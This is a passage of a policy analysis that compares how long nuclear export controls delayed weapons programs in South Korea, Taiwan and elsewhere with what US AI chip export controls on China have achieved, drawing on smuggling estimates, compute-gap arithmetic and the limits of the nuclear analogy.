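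| Buyers and copiers of Scuds | Egypt, Syria | Little or no delay |
| Programs with a willing outside supplier | Pakistan, Iran | Probably a small delay, of unknown length |
| Programs well established before 1987 | India, Israel | Some delay, of unknown length |
| Programs dependent on Western firms | Argentina, Brazil | Under four years for Condor II before it ended, and two to eight for Brazil's launcher |

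Only the last row contains estimates in years, and these are limits, not measurements. The countries in that row also wanted American credit, trade or technology, so they had reasons, which Iran and North Korea lacked, to stop their missile programs. Some of the apparent effect of denying them parts may therefore come from threats to withhold these other benefits.

Researchers could use the 300-kilometre threshold to test whether controls slowed missile development. If they did, projects above the threshold should have taken longer after 1987 than before, while the time taken by projects well below it should have changed much less. Subtracting the change for short missiles from the change for long ones would remove the effects of the Cold War's end and of falling demand, as long as these affected both groups alike. Researchers would have to measure the time from first design to first successful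 flight, leave out purchased missiles, and watch for governments that understated a missile's range to stay under the limit.

The members could help by publishing their old refusals, which they already share with one another privately. For Condor II, the dates when the guidance suppliers stopped work would show whether the embargo caused the guidance problems or Argentina's engineers were already stuck. For India, the most useful document would be the space agency's schedule from before 1993, which would show when it expected to build its own engine with Russian help.

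## What happened in the time gained

For most nuclear programs, plausible estimates of the delay caused by denial range from zero to about five years. That delay matters far more if the government gives up in the meantime than if it just gets its bomb a little later. The usual examples of governments that gave up are South Korea and Taiwan, which both sought reprocessing technology in the 1970s and never built a bomb. But the United States was threatening both governments while pressing their suppliers not to sell, so the threats may be what stopped them.

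### South Korea

President Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb because he doubted American protection. Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, traces the weapons project to the Nixon administration's plan to withdraw US troops. Park set up institutes to work on weapons and missiles, and sought a reprocessing plant from France. In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons eventually, according to the National Security Archive (2017). In June 1975 Park told an American newspaper that South Korea would have to develop a nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

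Washington first tried both threats and rewards. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* proposed telling Seoul that its planned reprocessing plant could jeopardise an American loan for Kori-2, its second US-built power reactor, and offering it a share in a future multinational reprocessing plant in East Asia. In September 1975 the acting foreign minister refused to cancel the Korean plant, according to the Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*. Another memorandum, held by the National Security Archive, put the threatened loss at $249 million in reactor credits. Congressional committees had already warned that they were unlikely to approve the money unless Seoul dropped the plant.

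By December Seoul was asking for "concrete information" about the nuclear aid it would get in return for cancelling the French reprocessing plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Canada, meanwhile, would not sell South Korea reactors unless it promised not to go ahead with the plant. Park gave up the plant in January 1976.

France agreed with American policy but would not cancel the export on its own, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. South Korea would therefore probably have got its plant without the threats, and a refusal by the supplier does not explain why it didn't. Canada did threaten to refuse a sale, but of its own reactors rather than the plant.

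Losing the plant did not end the program either. Park suspended it only in December 1976, eleven months later and under heavy American pressure, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Han writes that the weapons and missile institutes survived until 1982, when Park's successor closed them, although Henry Kissinger had agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow" (History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*).

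Pakistan also ordered this kind of plant from France, but France cancelled the order and Pakistan went on to enrich uranium instead. South Korea's program ended after it cancelled its own order. Two cases can't prove much, especially as South Korea had American troops on its soil and Pakistan did not, but they suggest that the threat did more than the loss of the plant to end South Korea's program.

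Threatening South Korea's security ties was also risky, because fear of losing them had led Seoul to start the project. The Ford administration addressed this by promising to keep US troops and tactical nuclear weapons there. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, think Seoul had been willing to stop before January 1976 and was holding out for better terms, with help from France's atomic energy commission. If so, Washington was partly making concessions to end a bargaining position, and the technology mattered even less.

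### Taiwan

In 1972 the CIA estimated that a research reactor Taiwan had bought from Canada could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, though Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. Taiwan still needed a way to extract the plutonium. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified cables to follow the confrontations that followed.

| Year | What American officials learned | How Taiwan responded |
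|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Taiwan had approached Belgian and French firms about a reprocessing plant | The foreign minister said it had "definitely dropped" the idea |
| 1976 | Its nuclear research institute was secretly seeking the technology | It promised in writing to stop all reprocessing activity |
| 1977 | The institute was in touch with a Dutch firm, and the reactor's fuel pond had an exit that inspectors weren't watching | It ended a reprocessing contract, closed a laboratory and stopped the reactor |
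| 1978 | There were signs of secret enrichment research | Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, denied any intention to build a weapon |
| 1988 | The institute had a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material | It settled the matter quickly, after Washington demanded that it dismantle the cell and shut the reactor |

European firms were willing to talk to Taiwan, and Kroenig counts it as a recipient of French help from 1975. American pressure on Taipei, more than any supplier's refusal, ended the reprocessing deal. It also reversed work Taiwan had already done, which a refusal can't do. In 1977 Washington demanded that Taiwan send all its plutonium to the United States and place every nuclear facility under the US-Taiwan agreement. Taiwan stopped a working reactor, and most of the institute's leaders were told it was for routine maintenance.

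The United States could do this because it protected Taiwan, supplied its nuclear power industry and had agents, recruited by the CIA, inside the institute. American teams also inspected the institute repeatedly. The institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family in January 1988, shortly before Americans found the hot cell. Chiang complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

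Taiwan had still not separated any plutonium in 1988, ten years after the CIA's earliest estimated date for a weapon. The United States had to intervene repeatedly to get this delay, and no political settlement came with it. Washington broke off diplomatic relations at the start of 1979 and let its defence treaty with Taiwan expire, which gave Taipei more reason to want a bomb. One senior official told a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Taiwan's dependence and American monitoring seem to have held the program back even though the motive for it remained.

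Burr (2007) saw little in this to encourage American policy on Iran, because Washington had no comparable leverage over Tehran, or over India and Pakistan in the 1970s.

### Deterring programs that never started

Threats of this kind may also have prevented programs that nobody can list because they never began. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions, such as cutting off aid, trade or military support, have mostly failed against programs already under way. Miller also argues that they have deterred other governments from starting programs since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the penalties into law.

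Sanctions ended an existing program in only three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent, according to Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018). Matthew Fuhrmann discusses this figure in a review of the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea from 2002.

Miller's explanation is a selection effect. Leaders consider the likely penalties before they begin, and those with a lot to lose stay out, so the United States ends up imposing sanctions mostly on governments that have already decided they can bear them. Suppose that 20 governments would start a program if there were no penalty, and that 15 of them depend on the United States (the figures are invented). Once the threat is credible, 14 of those 15 never start. The other one misjudges the risk, starts, and stops when the sanctions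 arrive. The five governments that don't depend on the United States start and carry on. An observer would see six sanctioned programs and one success, a rate of 17 percent, although the policy had prevented or ended 15 of the 20 programs.

On Miller's account, sanctions should work against a program under way only if its government has miscalculated. Miller thinks South Korea and Taiwan did, because both began before American laws made penalties likely. Iraq, and Iran for a time, backed down because the sanctions were broader and more costly than they had expected. South Korea is a slightly awkward fit, because it gave up the French plant before the end of 1976, and Miller treats the threat of sanctions as generally credible only from then on. But the threat to South Korea was already credible, because the committees were ready to block its reactor credits.

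Since nobody can observe a program that never started, Miller looked for indirect evidence. He used data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and compared them by how much they depended on the United States, which he measures in the book by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. If the threat deters, dependent countries should be less likely than others to seek a bomb after the laws passed. He found that they were, and in his doctoral dissertation (Miller 2014) he concludes that deterrence largely accounts for the decline in new programs.

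Hymans's chart gives a rough check on the decline. Of the 17 projects it lists, 12 began in the 35 years from 1942 to 1976, and only five began in the next 35, in Brazil, North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Four of those countries were well outside the American sphere of influence, as Miller would predict. Brazil's project, which began in 1978, is harder to fit to that prediction.

The timing is the main weakness. The NPT came into force in 1970 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed a few years later, so a fall after 1976 could be due to either. In the introduction to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni 2021), Knox and Squassoni say that most observers mainly credit the treaty with halting the spread of nuclear weapons. Miller's result held when he allowed for which countries had joined the treaty. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may have changed the rules even for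 countries outside it, and that a variable for the years after 1970 would overlap too much with Miller's own variable to separate the two effects.

I think the pattern across countries is better evidence than the timing. Suppliers applied their rules to friends and enemies alike, and if anything were stricter with enemies. If denial had discouraged governments from starting programs, we would expect the effect to be strongest among those the suppliers distrusted most, but those are the governments that kept trying.

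Other reviewers doubt that the threat was as consistent as Miller's argument requires. Jayita Sarkar lists exemptions that Washington made for its own reasons, such as waivers for fuel shipments to India and its tolerance of Pakistan's program during the Afghan war. Julia Macdonald wants more evidence of what the targets believed. Taiwan's leaders may have taken the threats seriously and continued their program anyway, because they thought they could hide it or because they expected Washington to abandon them whatever they did.

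### Three programs that outlasted the pressure

Delay matters most for governments that sanctions can't deter, because those governments go ahead with their programs. Libya is the only one of Khan's customers to have given up its program. It did so in December 2003, after years of sanctions, the seizure of a cargo of centrifuge parts and the American invasion of Iraq that spring. Jacob (2023) compared Libya with Iraq, Taiwan and Iran and found that sanctions had at times helped to end programs, either by limiting resources or by changing a government's motives. A change of motives is the more plausible explanation for Libya, since Khan's network had sold it most of what it ordered. Libya had also failed to build a working plant, so it had less to lose by giving up the program. None of these causes should be given sole credit for the decision.

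Pakistan used its time better than the United States did, because Washington waived its sanctions once it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A delay can leave the targeted government in a stronger position than before.

North Korea's eight-year freeze was negotiated, but the country tested a bomb about four years after the deal broke down. So settlements can fail too, and a country that has kept its engineers and facilities can then resume quickly.

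### Does delay need a settlement?

Kemp and Montgomery both want governments to address the reasons why states seek nuclear weapons, as well as their supplies. They argue that a government that still wants a bomb will eventually find a way to make one, so denial only postpones the result unless someone removes the motive. The cases of Pakistan and South Korea support this. South Korea stopped once it had assurances about American troops.

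A settlement has to be believable to work. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a government restrains its program. Andrew Coe, another reviewer of Miller's book, similarly argues that rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped their programs.

The reply is that delay is worth having even if nobody is negotiating. Governments fall, money runs out and enemies make peace, and a program that is still unfinished is exposed to all of these. Hymans's chart allows a rough estimate of how much this is worth. The ten projects begun from 1970 onwards lasted 159 years in total, and six of them ended without a bomb. That is one abandonment for every 26.5 project-years, or about 3.8 percent a year. If the rate is constant, the chance that a program ends during a delay of *D* years is

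chance = 1 − (1 − 0.038)^D

Force ended two of the six, Iraq's and Syria's, so the last column leaves them out and uses a rate of 2.5 percent.

| Delay | Chance of abandonment, all causes | Without Iraq and Syria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7% | 5% |
| 5 years | 18% | 12% |
| 10 years | 32% | 22% |

These figures are probably too optimistic for the programs that worry suppliers most, because a determined government is less likely than average to give up, and one close to success may be less likely still. But even a 5 percent chance of preventing another country from getting nuclear weapons is valuable if the controls are cheap. Delay also means fewer years in which a crisis could involve the new weapons, even if the government never abandons the program.

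The claim that denial works only with a settlement looks wrong. Taiwan never built a nuclear weapon, though it had no settlement, and some programs collapse for internal reasons. The weaker claim that short delays rarely decide the outcome by themselves still holds.

To test whether denial itself makes governments give up, researchers would need to record refusals and threats separately, with dates, for every program, and then check whether governments gave up at a higher yearly rate when suppliers refused them than when suppliers were willing. If the rate is the same, denial only adds years in which something else might end the program, but if it is higher, denial also makes governments more likely to give up in any given year. The most useful cases would be those with only one of the two pressures, such as South Korea, which was under threat but had a willing supplier, and Pakistan in the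 1980s, when exports were blocked but the sanctions were waived.

Cabinet papers from the countries that abandoned their programs would help more than any dataset. They could show whether ministers were discussing parts they couldn't buy, or loans and troops they were afraid to lose. Geopolitical Monitor notes that historians lack such documents for South Korea, so even when it abandoned its program is uncertain.

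## What chip export controls have delayed so far

The controls on AI chips are only four years old, so there is much less evidence about them than about nuclear controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced chips used to train and run AI systems, and of the machines that make them. It has changed the rules often, which makes it hard to tell which version had which effect.

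### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. Its earliest rules covered only chipmaking equipment or particular companies, such as the Chinese technology firm Huawei, which it blacklisted in 2019, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI. The October 2022 rule went much further. It restricted advanced chips, sales for supercomputers and some items for making chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

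| Date | Change | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and some chipmaking items | Harder |
| October 2023 | Wider controls on chips | Harder |
| December 2024 | 140 more names on the blacklist, plus controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Harder |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules | Harder |
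| July 2025 | End of the H20 restrictions | Easier |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies | Easier |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions on Nvidia's more powerful H200 | Easier |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Harder |

The October 2023 entry comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the blacklist figure from Friedman and O'Casey's *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), and the suspension from BIS (2025). The Biden administration also issued an AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers for chip sales, but BIS never enforced it.

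When Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, so part of China's shortage since then has resulted from its own government's decision.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that it would refuse to license chips as powerful as the H200 for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with conditions. The seller must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. According to the Republican majority's account in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview*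 (2026), Teter told congressional investigators that he had shown the draft security conditions to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and passed on their edits.

The reopening led to many licences and few deliveries. Chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the requests date from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the records list the approved orders as "not shipped." On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia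 has since said it has stopped selling licensed H200s in China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October.

The November 2026 rule, which took effect on the 19th, covers Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

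Congress may soon go further. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The first would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. The second would require a way to track exported chips, and the third would tighten limits on chipmaking tools from Dutch and Japanese firms.

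### How many chips China has

Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents. They divide the peak number of simple (8-bit) operations a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it can overstate the value of a chip that is weak in either.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news reports about chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sells in a year.

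Known smuggling cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and estimates of undetected smuggling are mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggled chips, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number would be a million at a 10 percent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 percent. The size of the known cases is also uncertain. In the largest, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but their indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China.

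| Period | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

These figures are medians, so the two years don't add up to the totals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the AI training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

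Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimated about 2.7 million by adding up supplies, including computing power rented from Western cloud companies, which Epoch AI leaves out. It also estimated about 2.8 million from what Chinese companies' work requires, though that method involves more guessing. If every chip that BIS approved in 2026 had been as powerful as an H200, which counts as about one H100, delivering them all would have increased Epoch AI's total by roughly 44 percent.

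China's own chips have not filled the gap. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Chinese buyers legally received about a million from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Smuggled Nvidia chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which also suggests that Chinese chips are a poor substitute.

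### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap between the two countries' biggest sites is larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

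Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles about every nine months. America's total AI computing power is 7.2 times China's, a difference of 2.85 doublings. If America's total has grown at that rate, it was at China's present level about 26 months ago. The true gap is probably shorter, because sales grew faster in 2023.

These 26 months are a measure of how far China trails the United States. The delay caused by controls depends on how much computing power China would have had without them, and the same arithmetic applies:

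delay = 9 months × log₂(computing power without controls ÷ actual computing power)

| China's computing power without controls (invented) | Delay |
|---|---|
| Same as now | None |
| 1.5 times as much | 5 months |
| 2 times as much | 9 months |
| 3 times as much | 14 months |

The formula assumes that China's total also doubles every nine months. If it grows more slowly, the same shortfall causes a longer delay. Even so, the table shows why a large chip shortage may cause a fairly short delay when everyone's supply is growing so fast.

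### Why a lag between models is not the delay

The lag between American and Chinese models is the time from the release of an American model to the release of a Chinese one that does as well on the same tests. It varies with the test, so a lag measured on computer security tasks, for example, can't be applied to AI in general.

The delay caused by export controls is the difference between how far behind Chinese models are and how far behind they would have been without the controls. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind (an invented figure). If it would have been six months behind anyway, the controls have caused no delay. If it would have been two months behind, they have caused a delay of four months, and if it would have been three months ahead, the delay is nine months.

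Chinese companies' smaller budgets could also explain a lag. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's count. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Chinese firms might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. But the controls may be partly responsible for the low revenue, since a company short of chips can serve fewer customers.

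Government priorities are another explanation for China's lag on tests of AI capability. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate more on efficient models, getting people to use AI and putting it into physical machines. He attributed this partly to limited computing power and capital and partly to Beijing's policy. A country that doesn't put all its effort into building the most capable model will probably lag on these tests, whatever chips it can buy.

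A short lag doesn't show that the controls failed either. Chinese laboratories can learn from published American research, which takes much less computing power than making the same discoveries themselves. They may also be using chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The claim needs confirmation, but if it is right, the lag between models is weak evidence of how Chinese laboratories would do under controls with no gaps.

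### Do the controls bind or leak?

The best evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies is that they want far more American chips than they can legally buy. They pay a premium for smuggled ones, and the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that sellers expected a large market. The controls on equipment and memory also limit Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 because, it said, the memory is "important for advanced computing." Epoch AI thinks the controls hold back the main ways Huawei could increase its chips' performance.

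By the formula above, smuggling has shortened the delay by about five months. Without the smuggled third of its computing power, China would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of two million.

The H20 ban suggests that buyers adapt quickly. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025, China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or 55,000 a quarter if that took a year. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could have replaced most of the H20s blocked over those months, though some of the smuggled chips would have arrived without the ban.

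Renting chips remotely may soon matter as much as smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The American government left most remote access unrestricted until November. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that it might have done so deliberately, to watch what Chinese companies were doing, protect the market share of American cloud firms and keep the threat of restrictions in reserve. If so, it is slightly unfair to count rented chips as a failure of the controls, but they still reduce the delay.

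The claim that the controls have spurred Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge. Chan reports that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough to meet a large domestic demand for AI processors. This forecast looks much more favourable to Huawei than Epoch AI's, but it counts processors, which are of little use in AI without fast memory. China also wanted its own chip industry before 2022, as Washington had blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so the controls can't be the whole reason for its investment.

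On balance, the controls have probably reduced the computing power in China, but nobody has measured the reduction well. If China would have had 1.5 to 3 times as much computing power in an open market, the controls have delayed its growth in computing power by 5 to 14 months. That range depends on a guess about Chinese demand, and the delay to China's best models could be shorter or longer.

### Tests in the coming months

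The November 2026 rule may help show how much renting matters. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If Chinese laboratories that rented abroad then release new models more slowly, and companies that never rented abroad do not slow down, rented chips were important. This comparison is useful only if BIS refuses some of the licences.

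If BIS licensed as many H200s as Chinese companies wanted and Beijing allowed the imports, the number the companies bought would show roughly how much the controls had been holding them back. A grey-market premium that disappeared when legal sales resumed would mean that the controls had caused the shortage, while low sales at ordinary prices would suggest that the companies lacked money.

To test the effect on Chinese chipmaking, researchers would need records from before October 2022. They could compare how China's investment in advanced chips changed after that date with how its investment changed in technologies the United States didn't restrict. If chip investment rose much faster, the controls probably contributed. Researchers would also need to know how many finished chips Huawei produced with memory attached, because the processors can't be used without it.

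## How far the nuclear record applies to AI chips

The chip controls are too new to have produced good estimates of delay, so analysts may want to borrow estimates from the nuclear record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the secrecy of the 1940s, and others study the IAEA, arms treaties or the regulation of power stations. The works closest to export controls borrow the idea of controlling an input that is hard to make.

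### Who compares chips with uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, saying that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said they were, and a chip that crossed a forbidden border could disable itself. The paper argues that the comparison holds because computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, and cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

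But their main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, not to hold back China. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them a decisive lead. They hope China will guard its own chips, much as Russia secured its uranium with American help after the Soviet Union collapsed. Although their example of smuggling is a shipment that reaches China through Singapore, their argument gives only limited support to controls aimed mainly at China.

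Others do have China in mind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the October 2022 controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. It proposes a treaty that would restrict advanced chips to countries that track them and accept safeguards. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that selling advanced chips to China is "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to QOSHE's *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* (2026), a column that criticises him for it.

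Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical, countable and made by few companies. They compare training an AI model to enriching uranium and, more exactly, a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because a bomb uses up its uranium while a chip can train many models. Attempts to deny countries equipment, as with Iraq and Pakistan, are therefore more relevant to AI chips than the guarding of uranium stocks.

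AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that AI's value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. The last point is strong, but the second makes nuclear technology look easier to control than it was. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult, not because the ore is rare, and Kemp found that many countries had managed to enrich uranium.

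Hatz replies to such critics that the differences can be instructive too, because they may show that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for chips. That is fair, but while some differences suggest that denial would work less well for chips, others suggest it would work better.

### Makers and buyers

Chip controls have an advantage over nuclear controls because chipmaking is more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A Pakistani buyer refused by one European firm could often try another, but no other company sells machines comparable to ASML's best. AI Frontiers expects this advantage to be temporary,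 because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up.

The advantage is also much weaker once the chips leave the factory. Companies sell them in huge numbers, and they are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, which helps explain how many have been smuggled into China. Controls on chipmaking machines should be harder to evade, since the machines have far fewer buyers and sellers.

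Mass commercial demand makes the controls harder to maintain. Few companies depended on selling centrifuge parts to Pakistan, but China is a huge market for chips, so sellers have a strong reason to lobby for exemptions. CSIS's *Export Controls* criticizes Washington for using the controls to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and gain leverage in trade talks. Washington's reason for waiving sanctions on Pakistan disappeared when Soviet troops left Afghanistan, but the commercial incentive to sell chips will last as long as the demand does.

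Commercial demand also makes it harder to tell which orders to refuse. A firm that orders thousands of centrifuge rotors probably wants to enrich uranium, but a firm that orders thousands of AI chips could want them for many different purposes.

### Renting chips and copying models

A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre remotely, whereas a government that wanted to use centrifuges in another country would have to ship its uranium there and back. Remote access therefore weakens a ban on chip sales, and Sastry and colleagues warn that customers may prefer the providers least able to monitor them.

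The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, whereas a supplier can't easily take back a centrifuge. In this respect rented chips are more like the reactor fuel that gave Washington influence over Sweden and Taiwan. With any one customer, a government has to choose between cutting off access now, which causes some delay, and allowing it so that it can threaten a cutoff later.

Trained models have no close nuclear counterpart. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has it can copy. Enriched uranium can't be copied, so Pakistan had to receive it from China. A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, but Sastry and colleagues point out that someone with moderate expertise can use released weights without paying the enormous cost of training. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise contrasts the rare materials that fission requires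 with the ease of spreading AI models. This difference greatly weakens the case for using chip controls to keep any particular capability from spreading.

Theft can have the same effect as release. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes controlling weights, algorithms and data as well as chips, but says AI companies' security is unlikely to stop well-resourced governments. Hendrycks and colleagues think that trying to make security strong enough to stop them would do more harm than good, partly because American laboratories would lose many of their Chinese researchers.

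The United States briefly tried to control AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026). Anthropic couldn't immediately sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later reversed the ban on one model, Fable 5.

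The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the next day, which Graylin and Rosenwasser treat as a response. No laboratory trains such a model in a day, so the order could have influenced only the timing and marketing of the release. They have better evidence that Washington doesn't control the supply of good models from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open models had under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024, and about 61 percent of the usage among its top models in 2026.

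A country that has copied a model still needs chips to run it for many users at once. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both how many AI systems a country can run and how capable they are. Chip controls could therefore limit how widely China uses a capability even if they barely delay its arrival.

### How long a shortage of computing power lasts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so any given capability comes within reach of countries with fewer chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured this using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about five to 14 months.

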